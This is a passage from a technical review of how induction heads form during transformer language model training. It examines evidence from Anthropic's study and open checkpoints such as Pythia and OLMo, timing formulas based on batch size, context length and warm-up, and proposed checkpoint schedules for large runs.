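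The team predicted that if induction heads are the main mechanism, one-layer models should now go through the transition, and deeper models might do so earlier than usual. If induction heads are one of several large contributors, part of the improvement should come early and the rest at the usual time. The one-layer model did go through the transition, and the two-layer model did so earlier than its control.

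This is stronger evidence than a correlation alone, because the researchers changed the architecture and the jump moved. But smearing lets every head match on pairs of neighboring tokens, so it might also help heads other than induction heads.

The experiment also presents only models with one or two layers, although Olsson and colleagues describe the transition as moving earlier in "two-layer and larger models" and Barez and colleagues repeat the result for "deeper models". Olsson and colleagues concluded only that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large increase in in-context learning, and they rated the experiment as weak evidence about large models.

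### One run per size and no ablations at full scale

The team trained each model only once, so they could not tell whether an oddity came from the architecture or from that particular run. The six-layer model with MLPs, for example, had a spike in its loss that the team could not explain, and removing one of its induction heads changed the in-context learning score in the opposite direction from removing the others. The same doubt applies to any detail of the curves at 13 billion parameters.

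All six full-scale models were trained on text in the same order, so an unusually repetitive stretch around the third billion tokens would have reached them all at about the same point. Such a stretch could make the transition look sharper than it would be on other data. It is a poor explanation for the transition itself, because the small models also went through one, and they were trained on an earlier version of the dataset or on books alone.

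The study's strongest causal evidence comes from ablation, or disabling a head and measuring what the model loses. The team ran more than 50,000 ablations, but none on full-scale models because of the compute required. The number of heads grows with roughly the cube root of the number of parameters N, and the compute for each ablation is proportional to N, so the compute for a full set grows as about N^1.33. Going from 13 million to 13 billion parameters multiplies it by about 10,000.

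For large models, the link between induction heads and the jump in the score rests on timing, a few well-studied heads and analogy with small models. Olsson and colleagues therefore rated their evidence that induction heads provide most in-context learning as "strong, causal" for small attention-only models and "medium, correlational" for large ones. Other researchers have since disabled heads in models with several billion parameters.

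Two outside researchers added comments to the paper. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported that induction heads appear reliably in two-layer attention-only models. Tom Lieberum, then a student at the University of Amsterdam, found likely induction heads in public models, including GPT-Neo with 2.7 billion parameters. Lieberum's result is useful because it comes from a multi-billion-parameter model that Anthropic did not train. Neither researcher addressed when the heads formed, so their comments are not evidence that the change is abrupt.

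### Nothing above 13 billion parameters

In their abstract, Olsson and colleagues argue that induction heads may be the source of in-context learning in transformers "of any size". The largest model they study has 13 billion parameters, although the model family that Askell and colleagues describe goes up to 52 billion parameters and 64 layers.

Claiming from this study that the transition occurs in models with tens of billions of parameters is therefore an extrapolation. It is a reasonable one for the existence of induction heads and the height of the plateau, because both held from 13 million to 13 billion parameters without an obvious trend. Olsson and colleagues fairly asked where the change would be if large models worked differently. But they also raised the possibility that other combinations of heads take over part of the role of induction heads above some size, and that remains open.

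The study provides much less basis for extrapolating the sharpness of the phase change. Its detailed curves come from models with one to six layers, and the checkpoints at 2.7 and 13 billion parameters are too far apart to show whether the rise became wider or narrower. Supporting a claim that the transition is abrupt in models with tens of billions of parameters would require a training run at that scale with several checkpoints in the first few billion tokens.

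## What open model checkpoints show, and where they are missing

Open models let anyone repeat the original measurements on systems that Anthropic did not train. They help show when induction heads form only if the developer saved weights from before and after the transition, and the earliest saved weights often come too late. The evidence that multi-billion-parameter models contain induction heads is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the heads form abruptly.

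### Heads in finished models

Induction heads exist in models with more than 13 billion parameters. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports heads with high prefix-matching scores in various layers of the finished models Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. About 3 per cent of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3-8B scored 0.3 or more, and some scored as high as 0.98. The scoring method came from Bansal and colleagues, who published a case study of a 66-billion-parameter model in 2023.

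An induction head's score in a finished model does not show how the head formed, because a head that formed within a billion tokens and one that strengthened over a trillion could end with the same score. To observe formation, an analyst needs at least one checkpoint with a low score and a later one with a high score.

Aoyama and colleagues, Xu, Kapl and colleagues, and Feucht, Todd and colleagues (*The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, 2025) all followed heads through training, but their largest models have about 7 billion parameters. None of this work contains a formation curve for a model above 13 billion parameters, the size of Anthropic's largest full-scale model, and all its evidence beyond that size comes from finished models.

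### Three Pythia checkpoints near the transition

Pythia is a family of models from the research group EleutherAI, with sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI published 154 checkpoints for each size: the initial weights, steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and every thousandth step from 1,000 to 143,000. Aoyama and colleagues considered Pythia the only available family with checkpoints early enough to study how induction heads form.

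Each Pythia step processes about 2.1 million tokens, so steps 512, 1,000 and 2,000 correspond to 1.07, 2.10 and 4.19 billion tokens. Anthropic's full-scale models with a constant batch size have checkpoints at 1.07, 2.15 and 4.29 billion tokens, so Pythia's schedule is hardly any finer in the range that matters most for the phase change. But outsiders can measure every head in the Pythia models, and the larger Pythia models have these early checkpoints too.

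Aoyama and colleagues used Pythia models of up to 7 billion parameters and found that size made no significant difference to when induction heads emerged, once they accounted for batch size and context length. They describe their range of 50 million to 7 billion parameters as more than three orders of magnitude, but it is a factor of 140, or slightly over two orders of magnitude. Their finding is about when the rise starts and doesn't show that it is equally steep in small and large models.

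For Pythia, their formula predicts that prefix matching starts to rise at roughly step 400, or a little over 0.8 billion tokens. Xu's measurements of Pythia 1B fit this date. The head that is strongest in the finished model had a selectivity of 0.2 at 0.54 billion tokens and 3.9 at 1.07 billion, so its rise had begun by then. The first head passed 50 by 2.1 billion tokens. That is more than twice the predicted token count, but the prediction is for the start of the rise, and 50 is well above the level at which the rise starts.

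The strongest head also develops sooner than the rest of the group. Xu found that the strongest head in Pythia 1B had a selectivity of 125 at step 1,000, which is 70 per cent of the highest value at step 5,000. Only 20 of the model's 128 heads were above the noise floor at step 1,000, compared with 33 at step 5,000 (10.5 billion tokens), so the group kept growing for some part of the 8 billion tokens in between.

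Counts of strong heads in Pythia 1B are hard to compare with counts in other Pythia models because the total number of heads varies, so shares are more useful. The model table in Yin and Steinhardt lists 144 heads for the 160M model, 128 for 1B, 384 for 1.4B, and 1,024 each for 2.8B and 6.9B. Three strong heads are 2.3 per cent of all heads in Pythia 1B but only 0.3 per cent in the 2.8B and 6.9B models.

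At 6.9 billion parameters, Yin and Steinhardt used a version of the model trained on deduplicated data, whereas Feucht and colleagues used the standard version. These are separate training runs, so a difference between the two papers' results could come from the data. None of the studies discussed above reports when induction heads form in the 12-billion-parameter model, although its checkpoints would allow the same measurement.

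### Token and concept induction at 7 billion parameters

The induction heads described so far copy one token at a time. Feucht and colleagues also found concept induction heads, which copy a whole word or name. In their example, the tokenizer splits "waxwing" into "w", "ax" and "wing". Just before the word occurs again, a token induction head attends to the first token of the earlier occurrence, "w". A concept induction head attends to "wing", because models tend to store the meaning of a multi-token word at its last token.

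Feucht and colleagues identified both types by transferring the output of one head between two prompts:

1. They wrote a sequence of random tokens followed by a name, and then repeated it, stopping after the first token of the name.
2. They made a second prompt by replacing the first half with other random tokens, which left the model nothing to copy.
3. They took one head's output from the first prompt, at the position just before the name recurs, and inserted it at the same position in the second prompt.
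4. They measured how much this raised the probability of the second token of the name.

That token is two positions ahead, so an increase suggests that the head carries the whole name. The team averaged the effect over 1,024 names. To find token induction heads, they replaced the name with random tokens and measured the effect on the next token.

This test has an advantage over prefix matching because it measures what a head does to the output, including its effects through later layers. The team also calculated attention scores differently from other studies, multiplying each attention weight by the size of the vector that the head reads from that position. This reduces the influence of attention on an unimportant first token, but it means the scores are not directly comparable with Aoyama and colleagues' prefix-matching scores.

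Feucht and colleagues applied the tests to checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B. In OLMo-2-7B, some of the leading concept induction heads scored highly at copying single tokens before they scored highly at copying concepts. This suggests that some token induction heads turn into concept induction heads. The pattern was less clear in Pythia-6.9B.

The team suggested that the two types may still be partly fused in Pythia-6.9B because it trained on only 0.3 trillion tokens, compared with 4 trillion for OLMo-2-7B. If so, heads keep changing function long after the induction transition. Testing an OLMo-2-7B checkpoint near 0.3 trillion tokens would help check this explanation, which would be wrong if the two types were already separate by then.

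The published curves follow the four leading heads of each type, so they could miss heads that were strong early in training and later dropped out of the ranking. They show that both types develop during training in models of about 7 billion parameters, but the team does not report when the scores rise or establish whether either type forms abruptly.

### Why the first checkpoint usually comes too late

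Developers often save weights at intervals of a thousand steps or more, and large runs process millions of tokens per step. Aoyama and colleagues decided against OLMo, an earlier family from the same institute as OLMo-2, because its first checkpoint comes after 1,000 steps, when the model has processed 4 billion tokens. The version of OLMo 1B that Xu studied uses about half as many tokens per step, so its first checkpoint is at 2.1 billion tokens. OLMoE's first checkpoint is at step 5,000, or about 20 billion tokens.

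The first strong induction head in Pythia 1B formed by 2.1 billion tokens, and Aoyama and colleagues cite an earlier study that placed the transition between 64 million and 2 billion. A first checkpoint at 2 billion tokens is therefore likely to miss most of the transition, and one at 20 billion is about ten times too late. The 2-billion checkpoint would be early enough only if the transition came as late as Olsson and colleagues' upper estimate of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Developers who save checkpoints by step count are more likely to miss the transition if they train with larger batches, because it then happens at an earlier step.

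If the first checkpoint was saved after the transition, researchers can't tell when it happened or how much the in-context learning score jumped, because they have no score from before the transition.

Xu dates OLMoE's induction circuit to 20 billion tokens, when at least five heads had a selectivity above 50. But that is the first public checkpoint, so the heads could have formed at any earlier point.

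The dates for OLMo 1B are harder to interpret because Xu gives several. The main figure, 23 billion tokens, marks the first checkpoint at which three heads had passed the threshold. Elsewhere, Xu says the induction function appears at about 10 billion tokens. In a third set of figures, two of the three final heads had passed by 10 billion tokens and one by 2 billion, so the first public checkpoint may already contain an induction head.

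That third set needs caution, though. It also places one of Pythia 1B's final heads at 0.5 billion tokens, but in Xu's account of how the heads change over time, no head passes the threshold until 6.3 billion tokens on the same series of checkpoints. If the earlier date is correct, the lower limit of 1.07 billion tokens for Pythia 1B is too high. Xu would need to publish the selectivity of every head at each checkpoint to settle this.

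There are other reasons to be cautious about Xu's single-author preprint. Xu says Olsson and colleagues' models had at most 100 million parameters, but they included models with 24 and 40 layers and billions of parameters. Xu's study therefore does not extend the original finding to a larger scale, though it does independently examine public models and screen every head. Xu also reports 30 model runs but lists only 26 checkpoints.

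Xu attributes differences between Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B to their training data, listed in the preprint as the Pile and DCLM, two large text collections. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data, because OLMo 1B also has a different architecture, twice as many heads and ten times as much training. Each model was also trained only once, and their first checkpoints were saved at different points in training, so the comparison isn't good evidence that induction heads form later on one dataset than on the other.

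Kapl and colleagues trained their own models with 360 million, 1.7 billion and 3 billion parameters, but also saved weights too rarely to observe the transition. They saved the ordinary 3-billion-parameter model every 2,000 steps, or 4.7 billion tokens, and acknowledge that this spacing "does not resolve the earliest induction-head transition".

Their model that grew from four layers by copying its own layers gives a slightly better limit on when induction heads formed. Two heads in the original four layers already had high prefix-matching scores before the first copying, at about step 2,756 according to the growth schedule, so these induction heads had formed by 6.5 billion tokens. Ten of the finished model's twelve highest-scoring heads descended from those two. A head that forms early can therefore determine much of what a model grown by copying later contains, but this doesn't show how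 heads multiply in an ordinary model.

In the table, "first checkpoint" means the earliest checkpoint the developer published. For Kapl and colleagues' models, it means the earliest one for which they report prefix-matching scores. "M" and "B" stand for million and billion.

| Model | Parameters | First checkpoint, in tokens | Next checkpoints | Is the transition covered? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
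| Pythia | 70M to 12B | 0 | 1.07B, 2.10B and 4.19B near the transition | Yes, coarsely | In the 1B model, the first head passes selectivity 50 by 2.1B |
| OLMo 1B | 1B | 2.1B | 10B and 23B in Xu's series | At most the end of it | Three strong heads by 23B |
| OLMoE | 1B active, 7B in total | 20B | 41B and 104B in Xu's series | No | At least five strong heads at the first checkpoint |
| OLMo-2-7B | 7B | Not reported with the curves | Not reported with the curves | Unclear | Some token heads later copy concepts |
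| Depth-growth study, ordinary model | 360M | 10.5B | Every 10.5B | No | Later development only |
| Depth-growth study, ordinary model | 1.7B | 4.2B | Every 4.2B | Probably not | Later development only |
| Depth-growth study, ordinary model | 3B | 4.7B | Every 4.7B | Probably not | Later development only |

Repeating only the start of a model's training would fill these gaps and take much less compute than repeating all of it. Compute grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so training a 70-billion-parameter model on its first 5 billion tokens would take only about a sixth more compute than Kapl and colleagues' ordinary 3-billion-parameter model, which trained on 100 billion tokens. The greater difficulty is getting hardware that can train a 70-billion-parameter model at all.

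*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) describes a training rerun of this kind on a very small model, Pythia-14M (14 million parameters). The model's public checkpoints had shown only a hint of induction learning. The researchers trained it again and saved its weights every 100 steps for the first 20,000 steps. At Pythia's usual batch size, that is one checkpoint every 0.2 billion tokens, about ten times as often as in the public series after step 1,000.

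They tracked the heads' induction scores and how strongly the model's losses on repeated parts of a sequence were correlated under small random changes to its weights. The induction scores began to rise just before this correlation did, while the other heads remained inactive. Two checkpoints 2 billion tokens apart could not have shown which rose first. But the team used different hardware and a different data order, so this was a new run rather than a closer look at the original. Retraining a larger model would have the same limitation unless the developer could reproduce the original data order and initial weights.

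### The heads change after the transition

The heads that form in the transition may differ from those in the finished model. Xu compared the heads that passed the selectivity threshold at the end of training with those that passed at the first checkpoint where any did. The overlap (the number of heads in both groups divided by the number in at least one) was 0.33 in Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, and 0.29 in OLMoE.

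These overlaps are similar, but the groups of heads changed in different ways. For Pythia 1B, Xu's results fit an initial group of five heads and a final group of three, with two in common, so the overlap is 2/6. For OLMoE, they fit groups of five and four with two in common, or 2/7. OLMo 1B apparently kept its single initial head and gained two more, which also gives an overlap of 1/3.

Because the groups are so small, one head near the threshold can change the overlap considerably. Head 7 in layer 5 of Pythia 1B was one of the two strongest at first, with a selectivity of 164, but later fell to about the threshold of 50. Counting it in the final group would raise the overlap from 0.33 to 0.5. Xu found overlaps between 0.2 and 0.5 when varying the threshold from 30 to 100.

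The changes in individual heads are more convincing than the overlap. In Pythia 1B, a head outside the initial group reached a selectivity of 113 by the end. In OLMoE, one head rose from 25 to 165, while the two strongest early heads almost entirely lost the pattern.

To test whether the heads that lost the pattern still contributed to induction, Xu also set their outputs to zero. In Pythia 1B, removing three such heads lowered accuracy by 10.2 percentage points at the first checkpoint and had no harmful effect at the end. These heads had become attention sinks, which place most of their attention on the first token, whatever it is. In OLMoE, removing the heads that had faded lowered accuracy by 10.3 points at first and by 4 points at the end.

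The remaining effect in OLMoE came largely from heads that had switched from attending to the token after the earlier occurrence of the current token to attending to the earlier occurrence itself. Xu treats this as a step in the standard induction circuit, but that circuit, which consists of a previous-token head and an induction head, does not need it. It fits better with the alternative circuit that Olsson and colleagues suspected in GPT-2, which begins by finding the earlier occurrence. A model might therefore keep the ability to continue patterns while changing how it does so. The only evidence for this comes from a single OLMoE training run.

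Xu concludes that the ability is stable and only the heads change, but the accuracy figures do not fully support this. If removing a few heads lowers accuracy by more than 10 points at the first checkpoint, accuracy there must have been above 10 per cent. In the finished models it was only about 4 to 5 per cent, so it fell by at least half. The test gives only one earlier example of the pattern, so the models may have become less likely to copy after a single occurrence without becoming worse at continuing patterns in ordinary text.

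*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) also reports that many heads' prefix-matching scores rose suddenly to an early peak and then declined in an ordinarily trained model. Of the model's 128 heads, 12 reached scores above 0.8. This is useful support because the prefix-matching score, unlike Xu's selectivity ratio, has no baseline that could shift during training.

Some heads that lose the induction pattern may take on more complex functions, as the concept induction heads in OLMo-2-7B suggest. Kapl and colleagues also cite Yin and Steinhardt's finding that many function-vector heads first behave as induction heads.

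The in-context learning score can also decline. It fell during training in all three 3-billion-parameter models that Kapl and colleagues compared, because the models improved more at predicting early tokens than later ones. Olsson and colleagues had found that the score stayed near 0.4 nats after the transition. A low score or a small number of induction heads in a finished model is therefore not good evidence that its induction transition was weak.

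## Predicting when the transition will occur in a larger run

A developer who wants checkpoints from before and after the transition has to plan them before training starts. Aoyama and colleagues fitted a formula that uses batch size and context length, both known in advance, to estimate when the transition will occur. A run above 30 billion parameters usually has larger batches and longer contexts than any model in the fit, so the formula is better for choosing a range of steps to checkpoint than for predicting a single step.

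### Batch size and context length

Aoyama and colleagues trained two-layer models with 50 million parameters, each on a billion tokens of English web text. They varied the batch size from 4 to 512 sequences with a context of 1,024 tokens, then varied the context from 4 to 2,048 tokens with a batch size of 16. They also trained models with 125 million and 350 million parameters, in seven configurations each, and added six Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. No induction heads formed with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, which left 35 models for the fit.

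Larger batches and longer contexts both reduced the number of steps before prefix matching began to rise. Model size made no significant difference, so the final formula leaves it out:

steps = T / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

Here B is the number of sequences in a batch, C is the context length in tokens, and T is e^13.26, or about 574,000. Each step processes B × C tokens, so the token count is:

tokens = T × B^0.63 × C^0.38

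Doubling the batch size makes the transition occur after 23 per cent fewer steps but 55 per cent more tokens. Doubling the context length makes it occur after 35 per cent fewer steps but 30 per cent more tokens.

The predicted and observed token counts correlate at r = 0.986. This overstates the formula's accuracy, because both counts are the number of steps multiplied by the number of tokens per step, which varies by a factor of about 4,000 across the models. A harder test is to fit the formula to 28 of the models and predict the number of steps for the other seven. In five such rounds, the formula accounted for 77 to 93 per cent of the variance.

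The result for model size also does not rule out an effect. The 95 per cent interval for its exponent runs from −0.130 to 0.125, so a tenfold larger model could need between 26 per cent fewer and 33 per cent more steps to reach the transition.

Among very small models, size does seem to affect when induction heads form. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) retrained the four smallest Pythia models with frequent checkpoints. Their chosen windows for induction-head formation end at about step 2,000 for the 14M model, 1,200 for 31M, 1,000 for 70M and 800 for 160M. All four models use the same batch size and context length, so the formula gives the same emergence point for each. Although these steps mark the ends of the windows rather than the starts, and the difference shrinks as the models grow, they are still a reason not to treat "agnostic to model size" as a general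 law.

### Three predictions

| Run | B | C | Tokens per step | Predicted start, in steps | Predicted start, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 1,024 | 2,048 | 2.1 million | 390 | 0.8 billion |
| Hypothetical large run | 2,048 | 8,192 | 16.8 million | 130 | 2.1 billion |
| Anthropic's 2022 models | 128 | 8,192 | 1.05 million | 360 | 0.37 billion |

For Pythia, 1,024^0.37 is about 13 and 2,048^0.62 is about 113. Their product is about 1,470, and dividing 574,000 by it gives about 390 steps. The unrounded coefficients give the figure of about 410 mentioned earlier. The agreement with Pythia is not an independent test, because the fit includes six Pythia models.

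In the hypothetical large run, induction heads would start to form at about step 130. Large runs commonly spend a thousand steps or more raising the learning rate from near zero, so the transition would start well before this warm-up ends. A developer who saved the first checkpoint at step 1,000, after 16.8 billion tokens, would have no weights from before the transition.

This prediction extrapolates beyond the fitted range. The run processes eight times as many tokens per step as Pythia, which has the most of any configuration in the fit, and its context is four times as long as the longest in the fit. Pythia is also the only configuration above about half a million tokens per step, so few data support the formula even at the top of its range. Starting from Pythia's 390 steps and moving both exponents to the ends of their 95 per cent intervals gives 100 to 170 steps, assuming that a power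 law still holds.

There is evidence that the formula stops holding at large batch sizes. With a context of 1,024 tokens, Aoyama and colleagues found that the emergence point fell from about 3,200 steps to 970 as the batch grew from 16 to 128 sequences. Increasing the batch to 512 reduced it only to about 810 steps, a fall of 16 per cent, compared with the 40 per cent given by the formula. They suspect that averaging over more text eventually stops improving each update. If the number of steps never fell below Pythia's 390, the large run's transition would start at 6.6 billion tokens instead of 2.1 billion, which is still before step 1,000.

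### The mismatch with Anthropic's models

The predicted start for Anthropic's models, 0.37 billion tokens, is well before the observed window, which began at 1 or 2.5 billion tokens, depending on the range used. The small models' checkpoints were too close together for their spacing to explain the gap.

Part of the gap arises because the formula estimates only the onset, when attention to the right token first rises, whereas Anthropic's window also covers the jump in the in-context learning score, which depends on the model's output. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason why output measures might lag. It reports that in Pythia, the matrix that turns the residual stream into logits reorganises between roughly steps 512 and 1,600. Before then, the stream can contain information that the output does not yet show. For example, after "The keys to the cabinet", Pythia-1B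 at step 1,000 rates "is" as more likely than "are", but decoding the same internal state with the final model's matrix makes "are" more likely.

The long context may also matter. A longer context provides more text per step and more repeated patterns, but it also makes the right earlier token harder to find. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that the benefits level off while the difficulty keeps growing, and that their formula may apply only until the benefits level off. If contexts beyond 2,048 tokens brought no further reduction in steps, the prediction for Anthropic's models would be about 840 steps, or 0.88 billion tokens. That is close to the lower estimate of when the window began.

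Differences in data are a weaker explanation. When Aoyama and colleagues varied the share of passages that contained a repeated pair of tokens, the steepness of the rise changed, but its start did not move significantly. Architecture could also matter, particularly how a model represents position, because a previous-token head has to learn to attend exactly one token back. Nobody has varied the representation of position while holding Anthropic's other settings fixed.

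### Warm-up as a confound

The learning rate sets how much each step changes the weights, so steps early in warm-up change them less than later ones, but the formula counts all steps equally.

Aoyama and colleagues could not measure this effect because their models all had the same peak learning rate, 0.0005, and a warm-up that lasted 1 per cent of the run. Each run covered a billion tokens, so a larger batch meant fewer warm-up steps. With batches of 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, warm-up took only about 19 steps, and the heads emerged some 800 steps later. Some of the apparent effect of batch size may therefore come from warm-up length.

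In Anthropic's small models, warm-up took 1.5 billion tokens, or about 1,430 steps. If the learning rate rose linearly, it was only a quarter of its peak at the predicted start of the transition, step 357. A simple correction is to count accumulated learning rate instead of steps. After s steps of a linear warm-up that lasts W steps, the accumulated learning rate equals that of s²/(2W) steps at the peak rate. Setting this equal to 357 steps gives s = √(2 × 1,430 × 357), or about 1,010 steps. This is 1.06 billion tokens, which matches the start of the earlier window.

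However, the same correction fails for Pythia. In small runs on Pythia's data, He and colleagues used a warm-up of 1,430 steps, or 1 per cent of Pythia's 143,000 steps. If Pythia had the same warm-up, the correction would move its predicted start from step 390 to about step 1,060. This is too late, because Xu found a strong induction head in Pythia 1B by step 1,000. The two families also have almost the same predicted start in steps, so warm-up length alone cannot explain why the formula fits one and not the other. Peak learning rates could still contribute.

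A small experiment by Qu and Liu (2026), in *Emergence of Induction Head Depends on Learning Rate Schedule*, gives more direct evidence that warm-up matters. They trained a two-layer model with MLPs on web text and recorded the highest prefix-matching score of any head. No induction heads formed with a constant learning rate of 0.00006, 0.0006 or 0.006. Induction heads did form with a 100-step warm-up to 0.0006, but not with a warm-up to either of the other two rates, even after 5,000 steps at the highest rate. Of the warm-up lengths they tried, 100 steps produced induction heads fastest. Lowering the learning rate later in training made little difference.

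This short blog study covers one small architecture and reports no repeated runs, but it shows that a developer could mistake an effect of the learning rate for an effect of scale. Early changes may not all respond to the learning rate in the same way. He et al. halved the warm-up to 715 steps in a 31-million-parameter model, and the output matrix developed at the same time as before. They ran each setting once and did not measure induction heads.

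This problem affects the hypothetical large run more because its predicted start is so early. At step 130 of a 2,000-step warm-up, the learning rate is only 6.5 per cent of its peak. Correcting for accumulated learning rate would move the start to about step 720, or 12 billion tokens. If larger batches bring no further benefit, the same correction applied to Pythia's 390 steps gives about step 1,250, or 21 billion tokens. In that case, a first checkpoint at step 1,000 could fall shortly before the transition starts, but it would be unwise to rely on that.

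### How repetitive the text must be

Induction heads help only if the text repeats itself, and Aoyama and colleagues separate two aspects of repetition. Frequency, P_A, is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the context. Reliability, P_B, is the share of those recurrences that are followed by the same token as before. In the sequence A B C D E F A B E F, four of the ten tokens are recurrences, so the frequency is 0.4. Two of the four, A and E, are followed by the same token as before, so the reliability is 0.5.

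To see how much of each a model needs, the team generated text from the statistics of adjacent tokens in web text. They imposed chosen values of frequency and reliability on the second half of each 64-token sequence and trained 60 models on different combinations. The boundary between models with and without induction heads was approximately:

P_B = 0.156 × P_A^−0.378

On this line, the fitted model gives a best prefix-matching score of 0.5. Reaching that score requires a reliability of about 0.37 at a frequency of 0.1, and about 0.20 at a frequency of 0.5. Reliability matters more than the number of repeated pairs. Induction heads formed on text with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9, but not on text with a frequency of 0.9 and a reliability of 0.1, although both contain the same number of repeated pairs.

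Repetition alone did not always produce heads with high prefix-matching scores. In fully synthetic text whose underlying process chose each token independently of the previous one, no head reached a high score even with frequency and reliability both at 0.9. Some other measures did show partial induction, perhaps because imposing the repeats made the tokens depend on each other. With a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, induction heads formed only when tokens fell into categories and a few tokens were much more common than the rest, as in natural language.

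The boundary is not a dependable test of whether induction heads will form on a real corpus. In 1,024-token passages of CC-100, the web text that the team used, the average frequency is 0.46 and the average reliability is 0.14. The boundary requires a reliability of 0.21 at that frequency, yet induction heads formed on this corpus, probably because the average combines unreliable repeats of common words with very reliable repeats of names. The generated text had the same reliability for every token, so it contained no such reliable subset.

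For a large run, the measurements are more useful for estimating how steep the rise might be. The Pile, which Pythia trained on, has a frequency of 0.67 and a reliability of 0.53 at the same length, both far above the values for CC-100. Frequency and reliability also increase with context length. Ordinary text with a context of 8,192 tokens is therefore unlikely to prevent induction heads from forming. The rise may be slower on a less repetitive corpus, though, so the checkpoints need to cover a longer period after it starts.

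### No special batch sets off the change

If a few unusual documents triggered the transition, its timing would depend on when they appeared, and no formula based on batch size could predict it. Chen and colleagues tested this by estimating how much each training sample contributed to a particular induction head. Their score is:

influence of sample z = −∇f · H⁻¹∇L(z)

Here f measures how strongly the head raises the logit of the correct token on repeated random sequences, L(z) is the loss on sample z, and H describes the curvature of the loss. ∇ is the gradient, which shows how a quantity changes with each weight. The calculation includes only the head's own weights. The result estimates how much f would rise if sample z counted slightly more in training.

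The derivation assumes that the model has minimised its loss, which is far from true early in training, so the scores need an experimental check. The team retrained Pythia models with 14 million to 160 million parameters, either leaving out the gradients of high-scoring samples or adding extra copies of them. Removing at most a tenth of the samples delayed or weakened the heads, while adding copies made them form sooner. Removing or adding the same number of random samples had little effect. Many of the influential samples were highly repetitive text, such as XML, LaTeX, code and meaningless repeated strings.

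Repeated pairs of tokens don't account for the whole effect. The team also added samples matched to the high-influence ones on domain, entropy (how unpredictable the text is), and repeated pairs and triples of tokens. These matched samples helped less than the high-influence ones.

A tenth of the samples accounted for up to half of the total positive influence, but they were spread evenly over the early windows that the team analysed, which end by step 2,000. In the 14M model, the team replaced influential samples from steps 1,400 to 1,500 with ones from earlier or later intervals, and these worked as well. Induction scores also continued to rise when the team randomly masked 95 per cent of the samples in the formation window.

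Masking that many samples reduces a batch of 1,024 sequences to about 51. For a run that had this batch size from the beginning, the formula predicts that heads would still start to form, but after about three times as many steps, so the two studies agree at least that heads form. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model accumulates the necessary training steadily, even though the score rises abruptly. This supports predicting the transition from the amount of training, and is further evidence that an unusual stretch of data did not cause the transition in Anthropic's models.

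A developer can still shift the timing by changing the data. Chen and colleagues had a language model extract patterns from influential samples and write programs that generated similar text. Adding this text raised induction scores at the end of the training interval by about 10 to 16 per cent across the four model sizes. A large run that starts with an unusually high share of code or markup may therefore transition earlier than the formula predicts.

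### A checkpoint schedule above 30 billion parameters

The following schedule is for a run with 2,048 sequences of 8,192 tokens per batch:

| Steps | Save every | Tokens between checkpoints | What the interval covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 400 | 10 steps | 0.17 billion | The predicted start at step 130, and Pythia's at 390 |
| 400 to 1,000 | 25 steps | 0.42 billion | A slow rise, or a delay caused by warm-up |
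| 1,000 to 2,000 | 50 steps | 0.84 billion | An error as large as the one for Anthropic's models |
| After 2,000 | The usual interval | Depends on the run | Later changes in the heads |

The 2,000-step limit allows for a large prediction error. In Anthropic's models, the observed window ended at 8 to 13 times the predicted start, depending on which range is right. Thirteen times 130 steps is about 1,700. If the scores are still rising at step 2,000, the developer should keep saving every 50 steps until they level off.

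The schedule produces 85 checkpoints up to step 2,000. At 16 bits per weight, a 30-billion-parameter model takes 60 gigabytes, so these checkpoints need about 5 terabytes. Saving the optimiser's state with a few of them would let the developer restart training from those checkpoints. Computing the prefix-matching and in-context learning scores every few steps during training, and logging the training loss at every step, would give finer timing without extra checkpoints.

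Many developers start with a small batch and increase it later. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) reports that a run with a growing batch took 43 per cent fewer steps than a small-batch run and ended with slightly lower loss, while a run with a large batch throughout had the worst loss of the three. When the batch grows, the prediction depends on the batch size during the first few hundred steps. If the hypothetical run started with 256 sequences per batch, the predicted start of the transition would come later in steps, moving from 130 to about 280, but earlier in tokens, moving from 2.1 billion to 0.6 billion.

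If the batch size grows before the predicted start, the developer can sum B^0.37 × C^0.62 over the steps until the total reaches 574,000. This extension is untested because all the models in the fit had a constant batch size. It is therefore safer to set the schedule in steps than in tokens, and best not to increase the batch size until the scores have levelled off.

### Control runs for warm-up and batch size

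A single large run cannot show whether an unexpected date comes from the model's size, its warm-up or its batch size. Smaller models can help separate these. For example, the developer could train a 1-billion-parameter model on the same data, with the same tokenizer, context length and peak learning rate, for 2,000 steps in each of four configurations:

| Sequences per batch | Warm-up, in steps | Start if every step counts equally | Start if accumulated learning rate counts |
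|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 500 | 130 | 360 |
| 2,048 | 2,000 | 130 | 720 |
| 256 | 500 | 280 | 530 |
| 256 | 2,000 | 280 | 1,050 |

The ratios are more reliable than the individual start times, because the last column depends on a constant that Aoyama and colleagues fitted to runs with other learning rates. If accumulated learning rate determines the timing, the longer warm-up should roughly double the number of steps before the rise. If warm-up has no effect, the start of the rise should change only with the batch size.

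Training each configuration with two random seeds would take about 15 per cent of the compute that a 30-billion-parameter model uses in its first 2,000 steps. One configuration should serve as a control by matching the large run's warm-up and batch size. If the transition's timing or steepness differs between the control and the large run by more than it varies between seeds, that would suggest an effect of model size, provided that both models have the same peak learning rate. Developers often lower the peak rate for larger models, in which case the control needs an additional run at the lower rate.

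Warm-up must last the same number of steps when the batch size changes. If the developer fixed it in tokens instead, reducing the batch from 2,048 to 256 sequences would also make warm-up eight times longer in steps, and the comparison would again mix the effects of batch size and warm-up length.

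## Why the change is abrupt, and whether size should smooth it

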